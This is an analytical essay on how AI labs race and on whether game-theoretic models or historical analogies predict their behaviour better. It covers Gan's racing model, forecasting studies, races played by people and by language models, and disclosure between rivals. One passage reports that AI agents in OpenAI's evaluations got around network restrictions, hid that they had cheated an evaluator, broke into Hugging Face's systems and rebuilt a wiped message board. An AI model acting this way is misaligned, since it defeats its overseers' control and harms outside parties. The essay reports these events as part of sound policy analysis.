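Gan's paper is a good test of this dispute because readers can check its derivation, but its numbers have not been measured. In the paper's model, three labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. Each lab puts another 5 percent into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize, and labs that finish the takeoff period earlier are more likely to win it.

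A lab accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces the danger enough. Gan calls the required reduction the racing hurdle and derives it as

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. He sets r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. With three labs, that makes the prize worth three times what a lab is worth without it.

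The formula is easier to follow from one lab's point of view. Call a lab's value without the prize 1, so that the prize is 3. With equal odds, the lab expects 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2. A month's head start raises its chance of winning from 33.3 to 35 percent, which adds about 0.05, or 2.5 percent of what it expects. Finishing a month sooner is worth another 0.25 percent through discounting, so the lab gains 2.75 percent in all. Its own research produces only a third of the industry's hazard, however, so its own delay removes only a third of what a delay by all three labs would. The lab therefore accepts the month only if a delay by all three would reduce the cumulative hazard by at least 3 × 2.75, or 8.25 percent. (Gan expresses a fall of 0.01 in the cumulative hazard as 1 percent.)

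This 8.25 percent hurdle consists of 0.25 percentage points for discounting, 0.50 for the shared hazard and 7.5 for the contest. A common rule that sets one research share for every lab has a hurdle of only 0.25 percent, the part due to discounting. The contest term drops out because no lab's odds change when all the labs slow down together, and the hazard term drops out because the rule already accounts for the whole hazard.

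| | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share of computing power (%) | Probability of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.25 | 50 | 75 |
| Contest, but each lab counts all of its own hazard | 2.75 | 3.1 | 33 |
| Shared hazard, but no reward for a head start | 0.75 | 0.33 | 12 |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 6 |

Racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months. Under the common rule it takes 69.

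### Where the numbers come from

Gan built much of this comparison into the model from the start. He took the number of labs from the AI Futures Project, along with its judgements of an 18-month takeoff and a 75 percent risk, and set the 50 percent research share himself. He then chose κ so that three racing labs would settle on exactly that share. The model therefore shows what kind of contest would explain why labs raced under those conditions, but doesn't predict that they will.

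Discounting and the shared hazard can't explain why labs race so fast, so Gan attributes the remainder to the contest. Green and Shapiro would probably recognise this procedure from the theory of voting, where civic duty was used in much the same way. Gan acknowledges that his target largely determines the contest's share of the hurdle. In real labs, the remainder could include other motives, such as pressure from investors, scientific ambition, or a chief executive's belief that the world is safer if his own company wins.

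The complaint would be much weaker if someone measured κ separately. Gan's value implies that a lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, and researchers could compare that with what happened to companies that led earlier generations of AI. Arbel and Tokson give some reason to expect a lower figure. They point out that AI products have few network effects (benefits to each user from a product having more users), that users switch between models on cost and convenience, and that labs change places on the leaderboards every month, though they admit there are strong arguments on both sides. If a head start mattered half as much as Gan assumes, racing labs would use 8 percent of their computing power for research instead of 50, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49 percent.

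The 69 months and 6 percent follow from the model, but they depend on how much safety researchers learn during a delay. Gan infers the rate of learning from another of the AI Futures Project's judgements. The group thought that the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped that risk. Gan treats this fall as the effect of a 12-month pause, and says that this is an assumption. The assumption implies that a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. If researchers kept up that rate for 69 months, they would cut the danger more than 300-fold. They might instead run out of easy discoveries, or learn little until they had more advanced models to study.

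The common rule also relies on progress from new chips. Labs that use 0.06 percent of their computing power for research have almost stopped doing it, and they finish in under six years only because the model assumes their total computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. Over 69 months, it grows about 2,900-fold. Investors seem unlikely to pay for so many chips if the labs have nearly stopped improving their models, and if computing power grew more slowly, labs using the same share for research would take longer to finish. Gan also reports a more modest rule, which is allowed to delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year. In its best version, labs use 7.7 percent of their computing power for research, the period lasts 30 months and the risk is 47 percent.

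### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Gan's main result is that the contest explains most of the gap in the probability of catastrophe between racing and the common rule. If the prize no longer depends on finishing early, the probability falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 63 of the gap's 69 percentage points, or 91 percent. But this share depends on the order in which the changes are made. If each lab first has to count all of the hazard its own research adds, the probability falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap.

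Both calculations are correct. A lab that counts only a third of its hazard needs three times the reduction in danger before it will accept a delay, so the shared hazard triples the contest's pressure against delay. Most of the danger comes from the combination of the two and can't be assigned to either alone. Gan reports both orders and their average, 65 percent. A government that saw only the 91 percent figure might decide against making labs liable for the harm they risk. But in the model, a measure that made each lab count its full hazard would remove 42 of the 69 points, even if the contest stayed the same.

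The result also assumes that the labs believe the 75 percent figure. Gan cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimates ranged from 5 to 10 percent. If the probability at full speed were 10 percent, a month's delay by labs that spent half their computing power on research would reduce the cumulative hazard by only 0.63 percent. Because of discounting and the shared hazard, the reduction would have to be at least 0.75 percent to justify the delay, so labs would spend at least half their computing power on research even without a prize for being early. Gan calculates that the reduction would reach 0.75 percent if the probability at full speed were about 11.8 percent.

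The survey figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers weren't estimating the danger of a takeoff at full speed, which is presumably higher. Still, the heads of labs may race mainly because they think the danger is small. That explanation fits the imposed research share as well as the contest does, but it calls for a different remedy, because changing the prize would have little effect on a lab that needed convincing about the danger.

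The calibration also breaks down when the takeoff period is short. In the model, delay gives safety researchers time to learn more before each new level of capability, but it also exposes the world to existing systems for longer. With an 18-month takeoff and half of computing power going to research, a month's delay gains 10.8 percent from learning and loses 2.6 percent from exposure, for a net gain of about 8 percent. With a 9-month takeoff, the same danger is concentrated in half the time, so the loss from exposure rises to 6.4 percent and the net gain falls to 4.6 percent.

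If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes racing labs settle on the imposed 50 percent share. At nine months, a lab whose rivals chose that share would do better either to slow almost to a halt or to race as fast as it could. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the length of takeoff run from 9 to 18 months, so a takeoff this short is a real possibility. Although the 50 percent share fails for these short takeoffs, labs in the model still race. If Gan keeps κ at its original value, labs facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months devote 95 percent of their computing power to research, the most the model allows.

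### Which results survive a change of assumptions

The table lists some of Gan's checks. For the case with a 25 percent risk, he refitted the model so that labs again chose the 50 percent share. In the other cases he kept κ at 0.075, except where the row shows a different value.

| Assumption changed | Racing: research share (%) | Racing: months | Racing: risk (%) | Common rule: risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
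| None | 50 | 18 | 75 | 6 |
| Head start half as decisive | 8 | 29 | 49 | 6 |
| Head start twice as decisive | 95 | 15 | 81 | 6 |
| Two labs | 11 | 28 | 53 | 6 |
| Four labs | 95 | 15 | 81 | 6 |
| 12-month takeoff at full speed | 95 | 9 | 79 | 8 |
| 36-month takeoff at full speed | 33 | 39 | 66 | 4 |
| 25 percent risk at full speed | 50 | 18 | 25 | 4 |

In every row, labs that race are in more danger than labs under a common rule. The difference ranges from 21 to 75 percentage points, so any single figure would be of very little help to an official weighing the benefits of a common rule against its drawbacks. The table probably understates the uncertainty because each row changes only one assumption.

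The direction of the result also depends on the model's assumptions. If safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, going slower would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. Anyone who uses the model to argue for pacing therefore also needs evidence, from outside the game theory, that the extra time would produce useful safety research.

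The effect of adding labs is less certain than the table suggests. Gan holds the industry's total hazard fixed at any given research share, so each lab in a larger industry is responsible for a smaller part of it. If each new lab brings its own hazard, labs may respond to more competition by spending less on research. The total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five, but he hasn't proved that it always does. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assumed that firms divide a fixed pool of resources and also found that more firms mean more danger. That two different assumptions lead to the same result makes it somewhat more credible.

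Gan's most fragile result is about whether rivals will follow a lab that slows down. When one of three labs slows slightly, the other two become more likely to win. Each now expects to be worth more, so a further gain from speed matters proportionally less, which is a reason to slow down. But each is also closer to an even chance of winning, where a head start shifts the odds most, which is a reason to speed up. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's other value and speed up if it is worth less. Gan assumes a prize of exactly three times, so in his baseline rivals don't respond to a slight slowdown. He chose that prize without evidence about real labs, and a small change to it would make rivals either slow down or speed up.

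A drastic slowdown by one lab has a clearer effect in the baseline. If the lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, the other labs cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This drop is only 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve, and the restrained lab would gain by speeding up again. An accord on safety audits that lets labs choose their own research shares, as the September accord does, doesn't change the hurdle.

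### When the facts change quickly

A modeller can respond to new facts much faster than a historian. Gan, for example, recalculated his results for takeoff periods from 9 to 36 months. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, then checked the output himself. He also published a version that readers can run in a browser.

However, new numbers help only if the structure of the model still fits. In Gan's main model, each lab advances by itself and keeps its findings private. Arbel and Tokson argue that knowledge about AI leaks, so a leader that speeds up may speed up its competitors too. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, and revealed little about how it worked. But the release showed competitors that the approach could succeed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. In Arbel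 and Tokson's account, the American lead had depended mainly on chips, data and money, and o1 shifted the contest toward algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate for themselves. Changing κ can't represent this leakage, because κ measures only how much a head start is worth, not how much of it is lost when knowledge leaks.

Gan solves the extreme case in which every lab publishes its findings on capabilities at once. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research changes the whole industry's finishing date and hazard in the same proportion. The labs therefore slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it. Actual leaks take months, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals, which the model omits. Real labs are somewhere between the private race and full publication, and a change in how fast findings spread could matter more than any number in the table.

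Fast change therefore probably harms models less than precedents, as long as people use the models to find the direction of an effect. That direction holds for as long as the mechanism behind it operates, and readers can check whether it still does because a model makes the mechanism explicit. Estimates of an effect's size go out of date as easily as historical comparisons. Gan could quickly put a new forecast of the takeoff period into his code, but the 75 percent figure would still be a judgement, and faster progress gives researchers less time to replace it with a measurement.

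## Which method predicts better

A method can rest on unmeasured judgements and still lead to correct forecasts. Researchers can compare methods by collecting forecasts from people who use different ones and counting how many come true. They can also put people in a small artificial race and compare their behaviour with what theory predicts. For AI itself, they can take claims that theorists and historians published before the events of 2026 and check them against those events.

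### Forecasts of real disputes

Kesten Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) compared three forecasting methods on six real disputes that few people would recognise, including a nurses' pay dispute, a steel company's investment decision, and a sit-in by artists who wanted money from their government. Participants read a description of a dispute and a list of three to six possible decisions. One group, with no special knowledge or method, chose the decision they thought most likely. Role-players, most of them students, acted out the dispute, and Green counted the decision they reached as their forecast. For the third method, he emailed 558 addresses, mostly of Game Theory Society members, and received forecasts from 21 game theorists.

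The game theorists were right 37 percent of the time, the unaided judges 28 percent and the role-players 64 percent, compared with 27 percent for random choice. But the game theorists' lead over the unaided judges came from a single case, about a drug company's board and one of its products, which they got right 84 percent of the time. On the other five disputes they averaged 28 percent, no better than chance. The drug case was also the only one in which the decision-makers faced no opponent, although game theory is meant for anticipating opponents. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green 2004) extended the comparison to eight disputes, and the lead disappeared. Game theorists were right 31 percent of the time, students without a method 32 percent, and role-players 62 percent.

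Historical cases helped more, at least when people used them methodically. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to list as many past cases similar to a new dispute as they could. The experts noted the similarities and differences, rated each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its outcome to one of the possible decisions in the new dispute. Green and Armstrong, not the experts, then took the outcome of the highest-rated case as the forecast. (J. Scott Armstrong, the forecasting researcher, is not the Armstrong of the 2013 race model.) Across eight disputes, these forecasts were right 46 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for experts who used no method.

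Green and Armstrong retell a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that shows how such a procedure can help. Kahneman was designing a school curriculum with a small team, whose members expected to need 18 to 30 months. He asked an experienced colleague to think of similar projects. The colleague recalled that about 40 percent of those teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's project took eight years. The colleague had already known how the similar projects went but hadn't used that knowledge in his own forecast.

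The table shows the percentage of forecasts that were right for the five disputes that appear in both sets of studies. It combines Green's 2002 figures with those in an earlier version of the analogies paper, Green and Armstrong (2004), *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*.

| Dispute | Random choice | Game theorists | Structured analogies | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' sit-in | 17 | 6 | 27 | 29 |
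| Supermarket distribution deal | 33 | 31 | 50 | 75 |
| Football players' pay | 25 | 29 | 57 | 60 |
| Steel investment | 33 | 22 | 38 | 59 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 50 | 57 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 28 | 46 | 61 |

The order is the same in every row except that the game theorists sometimes fall below chance. But each figure rests on only 8 to 22 forecasts, and different people took part in each study. In the analogies study, experts who couldn't think of a similar case went into the comparison group, which could make the method look better than it is if people who know more cases are better forecasters anyway. Green and Armstrong report that the experts without a similar case did slightly better than the rest of the comparison group, so the effect was probably small.

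Green and J. Scott Armstrong produced most of this evidence, and both prefer role-playing. In a commentary, *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), Armstrong argued that the design had favoured the game theorists and that their advantage over unaided judgement might be illusory. Other commentators raised concerns about the research, and Green replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that these did not threaten his conclusion. A replication by researchers with no stake in the result would be more informative than any of these exchanges.

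A more serious problem for applying the results to AI governance is that the game theorists may not have used much game theory. They spent about 40 minutes on each dispute. Green asked them how they had reached their forecasts, and five economics students rated the answers from 0 to 10 for signs of game theory. The average was 2.2. Forecasts with higher ratings were right slightly more often, 42 percent against 37, but the difference could easily be chance. Green replies that if experts who knew the purpose of the study didn't apply their theory, they must have found it unsuitable or too much trouble. That is a fair point about forecasting under time pressure, but it is little evidence about a model that somebody has spent months deriving. The results for structured analogies are equally little evidence about a careful study of archives, because the experts produced the analogies from memory.

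In the analogies study, the most accurate experts were those who could think of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one. They were right 60 percent of the time. Few people who compare AI with the atomic bomb have taken part in nuclear negotiations, and nobody has experience of a technology that does some of the work of improving itself. The 46 percent figure therefore seems a more realistic guide to how accurate analogies can be for AI. Even that may be too high, because it comes from events such as pay disputes and takeovers, which have happened many times.

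Experts who forecast without a method did badly. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a related study of disputes in which experts were right 28 percent of the time when they were confident and 41 percent when they weren't. According to Green and Armstrong, a 1999 study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that in foreign policy, 20 experts forecast the outcomes of conflicts no better than chance.

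Tetlock's larger study, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), followed 284 experts for years and asked them for probabilities. Researchers often score such forecasts by the squared distance between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Tetlock's experts did little better than chance and worse than simple extrapolation from past trends. Those who explained everything with one big idea, whom he called hedgehogs, did worse than the foxes, who drew on many. Tetlock's results don't favour either theory or history, because an analyst who sees a prisoner's dilemma in every rivalry is as much a hedgehog as one who sees the Baruch Plan in every treaty.

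Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments identified amateurs who forecast unusually well, but it isn't clear how much better they are than specialists. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, found only one study that compared a group of skilled forecasters with a group of experts, and the forecasters did about 3 percent better. The review also suggests, with only 40 percent confidence, that expertise may matter more in complicated fields such as machine learning.

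### People and language models in an artificial race

The role-players' success suggests that researchers could also study AI labs by having people act out a race under rules the researcher controls. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online, paired them, and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately: 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

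The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so the average race lasted nine rounds. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

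In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe finish with 9 + 50 = 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe have 18 + 50 = 68 each before any setback, but the risk of a setback lowers their average to 61 at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent. If one of these two instead plays Safe in the first round and Unsafe after that, this player finishes half a step behind, wins no prize, faces no setback and keeps 0.6 + 16 = 16.6 points. That is less than 61 or 27 but more than 7, so a calculating player would match a reckless rival all the way at the two lower risks but not at the highest.

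Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, in which players copy more successful strategies, turns this into a sharp prediction: almost everyone plays Unsafe at the two lower risks and almost nobody does at the highest. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, calculated the predicted rates and then had language models play the same game. The table shows the percentage of choices that were Unsafe. (The figures for people leave out the first round.)

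| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical prediction | 99 | 98 | 2 |
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| GPT-5 nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |

The theory was badly wrong about people. Domingos and Han registered the hypothesis that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and found no difference. They added the 10 percent group only after seeing those results and revising their model. Unsafe play was somewhat more common in that group, but 69 percent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two, so the drop from 64 to 56 may have another cause. They also predicted that people who took bigger gambles before the race would play Unsafe more often, and this was wrong too.

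The rival's last move did seem to matter. The estimates imply that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after the rival had chosen Safe. This is the most relevant result for whether labs will follow one that slows down, because it suggests that caution can spread between rivals as recklessness does. But Domingos and Han found the pattern while exploring the data, and they warn that it doesn't establish cause and effect. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose Unsafe mainly when both sides had just played Safe, and the result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another.

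Domingos and Han then fitted a model with four strategies, two of which copy the rival's last move. The model reproduced the general pattern once they allowed for a good deal of random behaviour. They chose the strategies after seeing how people played, so the model is an explanation that still needs testing on new players.

The experiment also left out the danger that most theories of the AI race are about, which is that a disaster at one team could harm them all. Only the winner could suffer a setback, and it did not reduce the other player's earnings. In the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the shared danger gives each team a reason to care about its rivals' precautions. Players in this experiment had no such reason, and might have behaved quite differently if one company's setback had wiped out both companies' earnings.

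Language models didn't behave like people or as the theory predicts. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, while averages for the seven models Pham and colleagues compared ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5 nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the sharp switch the theory predicts, playing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. But its overall average of 33 percent implies that it also played Safe at 60 percent risk, where the theory predicts Unsafe.

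Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using two of the models. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. The simplest version of the 2013 model and the later one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues both imply that safety should fall steadily as competitors join. Safety didn't fall steadily in these races, but this doesn't refute the prediction, because adding companies also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

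There are good reasons not to trust language models yet as replacements for the students in Green's role-plays, although they would let a researcher run thousands of races overnight. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Retelling the same game as a different story, with the letters P and Q in place of Safe and Unsafe, changed its rate of Unsafe play by up to 34 percentage points. Pham and colleagues didn't report the same test for the seven models in the main comparison, which may understand the game better.

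Instructions about character had an even larger effect. Telling a model that its company's executive loved risk rather than avoided it raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among human players, attitudes to risk made almost no difference to how they played. A simulation of a lab's chief executive could therefore mostly reflect the sentence the researcher wrote to describe that executive.

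People also varied far more than the models did. When Pham and colleagues grouped the players' opening moves into eleven patterns, the people used all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 player used one of two. This matters for forecasting labs because a handful of people decide how fast the leading companies develop AI. If individuals differ this much, the average of 340 strangers may be little help in predicting what any one of those people will do.

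### Claims made before the events of 2026

A more direct test is to compare claims with what the labs said and did after the claims were published. This excludes some of the most detailed work. Fudenberg and Koh's paper on pacing and Gan's both appeared after the heads of the leading labs called for slower development in mid-September 2026, so neither counts as a prediction of those statements. The table lists earlier claims that are definite enough to check.

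| Source and date | Claim | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: Armstrong and colleagues, October 2013 | Competing teams give up precautions | Developers ignore the call for a moratorium, 2023 | Right |
| Same model | Same claim | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026 | Right |
| Same model | Same claim | OpenAI pauses training, August and September 2026 | Wrong |
| Model: Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, May 2026 | Labs race although their leaders fear disaster and ask for regulation | Labs' statements on pacing, September 2026 | Right, but already visible |
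| History: Callander, 2025 | A growing industry becomes able to block regulation | White House accord, September 2026 | Partly right |
| History: Ferguson, June 2026 | China will discuss limits while it is still behind | US-China dialogue, September 2026 | Partly right |

The 2013 model did best on Anthropic's pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new policy no longer requires a pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor. This follows the same logic as the version of the model in which only the less able teams take risks. A historian could have made a similar forecast from encryption, where an agreement on restraint lapsed as the commercial stakes rose. Vermeer described that case in 2024 but did not predict that a particular lab would repeat it.

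The same model gives no reason to expect what OpenAI did. In August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company paused some of its training for two weeks, and in September it stopped training and evaluating its strongest models. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe what had gone wrong. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's evaluations got around network restrictions, tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator, and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, they built a new one within days.

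In most models, firms slow down when the danger rises, and OpenAI had learned that the danger was greater than it thought. This explains the pause, but only after the event. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams set their precautions once and learn nothing later. Historians know many cases in which an accident led to a halt, so they were better placed to predict the pause. Still, neither Vermeer's comparison of four technologies nor Zaidi and Dafoe's study of atomic energy predicted that a lab would stop its own training because its systems had attacked another company, so both methods missed what seems to have been the most important event that year.

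Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues published their model four months before the September statements, and the model fits those statements well. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly agreed, and each company could slow itself but not the others. But the economists were explaining a pattern of warnings and heavy investment that was already visible. Their model would deserve more credit if it had predicted when the warnings would lead to delays. Nobody has tested their claim that a convincing commitment to caution by one firm would slow its competitors, since Anthropic's six-week postponement is a weak commitment that the company can end at any time.

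The September 29 accord is just as hard to score. Its lack of penalties fits Callander's argument that a growing industry gains the power to resist rules. But Amodei was asking for binding federal law, which does not look like resistance. Callander may prove right if the companies support the idea of a bill and then oppose a specific one.

Ferguson's forecast was the boldest because it went against the Soviet precedent he was using. He was right that China would agree to talks before catching up. The two governments agreed to a dialogue in late September, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). But American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, so another round was fairly easy to predict, and talks fall well short of the arms control he proposed. The Soviets also sat on the United Nations commission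 in 1946 while they were building a bomb, so someone who simply applied the nuclear precedent could have predicted talks that produced no limits and claimed the dialogue as a success too.

The last event is Anthropic's announcement on November 30 that it would postpone its next training run. Fudenberg and Koh's paper did come before this one, but in the middle region of their theorem a rival may follow or keep racing, so no response from OpenAI could have proved the theorem wrong. A theory that allows both outcomes can't predict better than another method, but it can still be useful to a lab's board, which might want to know what would tip a rival one way or the other.

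On a generous count, three of the models' four predictions were right, and two of the predictions from the historical arguments were half right. That is far too little evidence to choose between the methods. In the studies of disputes, structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time and game theorists 31 percent. If two methods with those accuracies each forecast six independent events, the less accurate one would still match or beat the other about 40 percent of the time. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting a difference of that size would take roughly 160 forecasts from each method.

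The events of 2026 weren't independent either. The break-in at Hugging Face led to OpenAI's pauses and probably influenced the September statements and the accord, so a forecaster's results on several rows might have depended on whether they foresaw that one incident. Three of the six rows test the same sentence from 2013, and a sceptic could reach a different score by picking other papers. None of the claims in the table came with a probability or a deadline, so Tetlock's scoring can't be applied, and readers have to decide how much a "partly right" is worth.

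The next test is close, because Anthropic may begin its postponed training run in January 2027. Before then, a modeller and a historian could each publish the probability that it starts by the end of that month, and the probability that another leading lab postpones a run of its own first. If both gave 50 percent, they would not learn which method is better, only that neither was very informative.

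## One question answered both ways: should rivals know how far each lab has come?

A modeller and a historian could also work on the same question together. The best-known attempt is *Analytic Narratives* (1998), by Robert Bates, Avner Greif, Margaret Levi, Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and Barry Weingast. Each author took a historical episode, read the records to find out who the actors were and what they could do, and described their main choice as a game. The author then worked out what else should be true if the game was right, and went back to the records to check.

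Greif's chapter is about medieval Genoa, where rival clans kept fighting for control. From 1194 the city hired an outsider, the podestà, to govern for a year at a time with soldiers he brought with him. In Greif's model, the podestà keeps the peace if he is strong enough to tip a fight between clans, too weak to take the city for himself, and better off finishing his term than helping one side. This helps explain why the podestà couldn't trade with Genoese families or marry into them, and why he had to leave when his term ended.

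The social theorist Jon Elster criticised the book in *Rational Choice History* (2000) for having little direct evidence of what people had believed or wanted, treating large groups as single calculating actors, and neglecting emotion and uncertainty. As in the theory of voting, an author can revise such a game until it matches the story. The five authors replied in the same journal that a written model makes this harder, because readers can compare its assumptions with the known facts, check its logic and see whether a rival explanation does better. But a model can easily pass these checks if nobody can measure its key number.

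A good question for trying out the combined method is whether rival labs should know how far each has come. The models' results conflict, and governments have decades of experience inspecting one another's weapons.

### Why the models disagree

In the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, rivals who know more about each other often take more risks. This may be surprising, since a lab that overestimates its rival rushes needlessly. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and a wide spread of capability (μ = 6), the probability of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own, because both take full precautions. The probability is 2.1 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 8.1 percent if each knows both.

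The danger comes from the leader cutting safety to stay ahead. If the leader is ahead in capability by Δ and chooses a safety level s, the laggard can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it expects s × (1 − e), where e is enmity. The laggard does better by overtaking whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader has to keep its safety down to Δ/e. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.25 allows a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 0.05 allows only 0.1. Two teams that know they are equally capable take no precautions. If two very capable teams knew only their own capabilities, each would expect a weaker rival and take full precautions.

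The result depends on how much capability varies between teams, which μ measures. When μ is 1, even the strongest team can't feel secure enough to take full precautions if capabilities are secret, and disclosing them reduces the probability of disaster from 56 to 42 percent.

The 2013 model also assumes that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead allow for luck in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. In their model, a state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m, the race's decisiveness, determines how much a small lead raises the chance of winning.

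Consider two states that know they are level and have both chosen the safety level s. If one of them trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning is worth e × s more than losing. The trim also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases that the state would have won anyway. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = 2/(me),

and the states take full precautions if this is 1 or more. The table shows the results for an enmity of 0.5.

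| Decisiveness m | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 (%) | Safety level of two level states | Probability of disaster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 65 | 0.67 | 33 |
| 20 | 88 | 0.2 | 80 |
| Infinite (the 2013 model) | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Openness does worst when rival states are equally capable. Averaging over all pairs of states, Emery-Xu and colleagues find in their main example that openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, secrecy is more dangerous because the least capable states take the most risks, and they win more often when luck plays a larger part in the race. A decisiveness of 6 is high, since a state that dropped half of its precautions would win 95 percent of the time against an equally capable and fully careful rival.

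In both of these models, states choose their precautions once, so no state can use what it learns to reward a rival's restraint or punish its cheating. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond to each other, so firms can use information this way. They add a fixed lag between developing a model internally and deploying it, and each firm sees only what its rival has deployed. A firm that has agreed to pace itself can therefore race in secret until the lag ends. By then it has a lead that its rival can never close, because neither firm can go faster than full speed.

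In the example used earlier for this model, with a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 and racing side by side is worth 0.345. Racing forever against a rival that never noticed would be worth 0.417. If a firm cheats and expects its rival to notice eventually, cheating is worth between 0.345 and 0.417, and more the longer the lag before the rival notices. Cheating becomes as good as pacing at a lag of 0.61 units of time, when the cheat's lead raises its profits by about 36 percent for as long as both firms survive. The table repeats the calculation for other hazards, using the paper's formula. The last column uses the same annual scale as before, with a discount rate of 10 percent.

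| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives | On the annual scale |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing fails without any lag | Pacing fails without any lag |
| 0.51 | 0.008 | 3 months |
| 0.55 | 0.04 | 15 months |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 6 years |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 18 years |
| 1 or above | Any | Any |

The annual figures shouldn't reassure anyone, because they are based on a time scale in which the profits of two racing firms grow by only about 3 percent a year. If one unit of time is a year instead, their profits grow 2.7-fold a year and the 18 years become about seven months, though the discount rate is then an implausible 300 percent. The theory shows that there is a critical lag when the hazard is in the middle range, but it doesn't establish whether that lag is days or decades long.

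Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an "embedded evaluator" such as METR. Their theorem implies that this helps only in the middle range, because below it firms race even when they can see all of each other's progress, and above it they can pace without the added disclosure.

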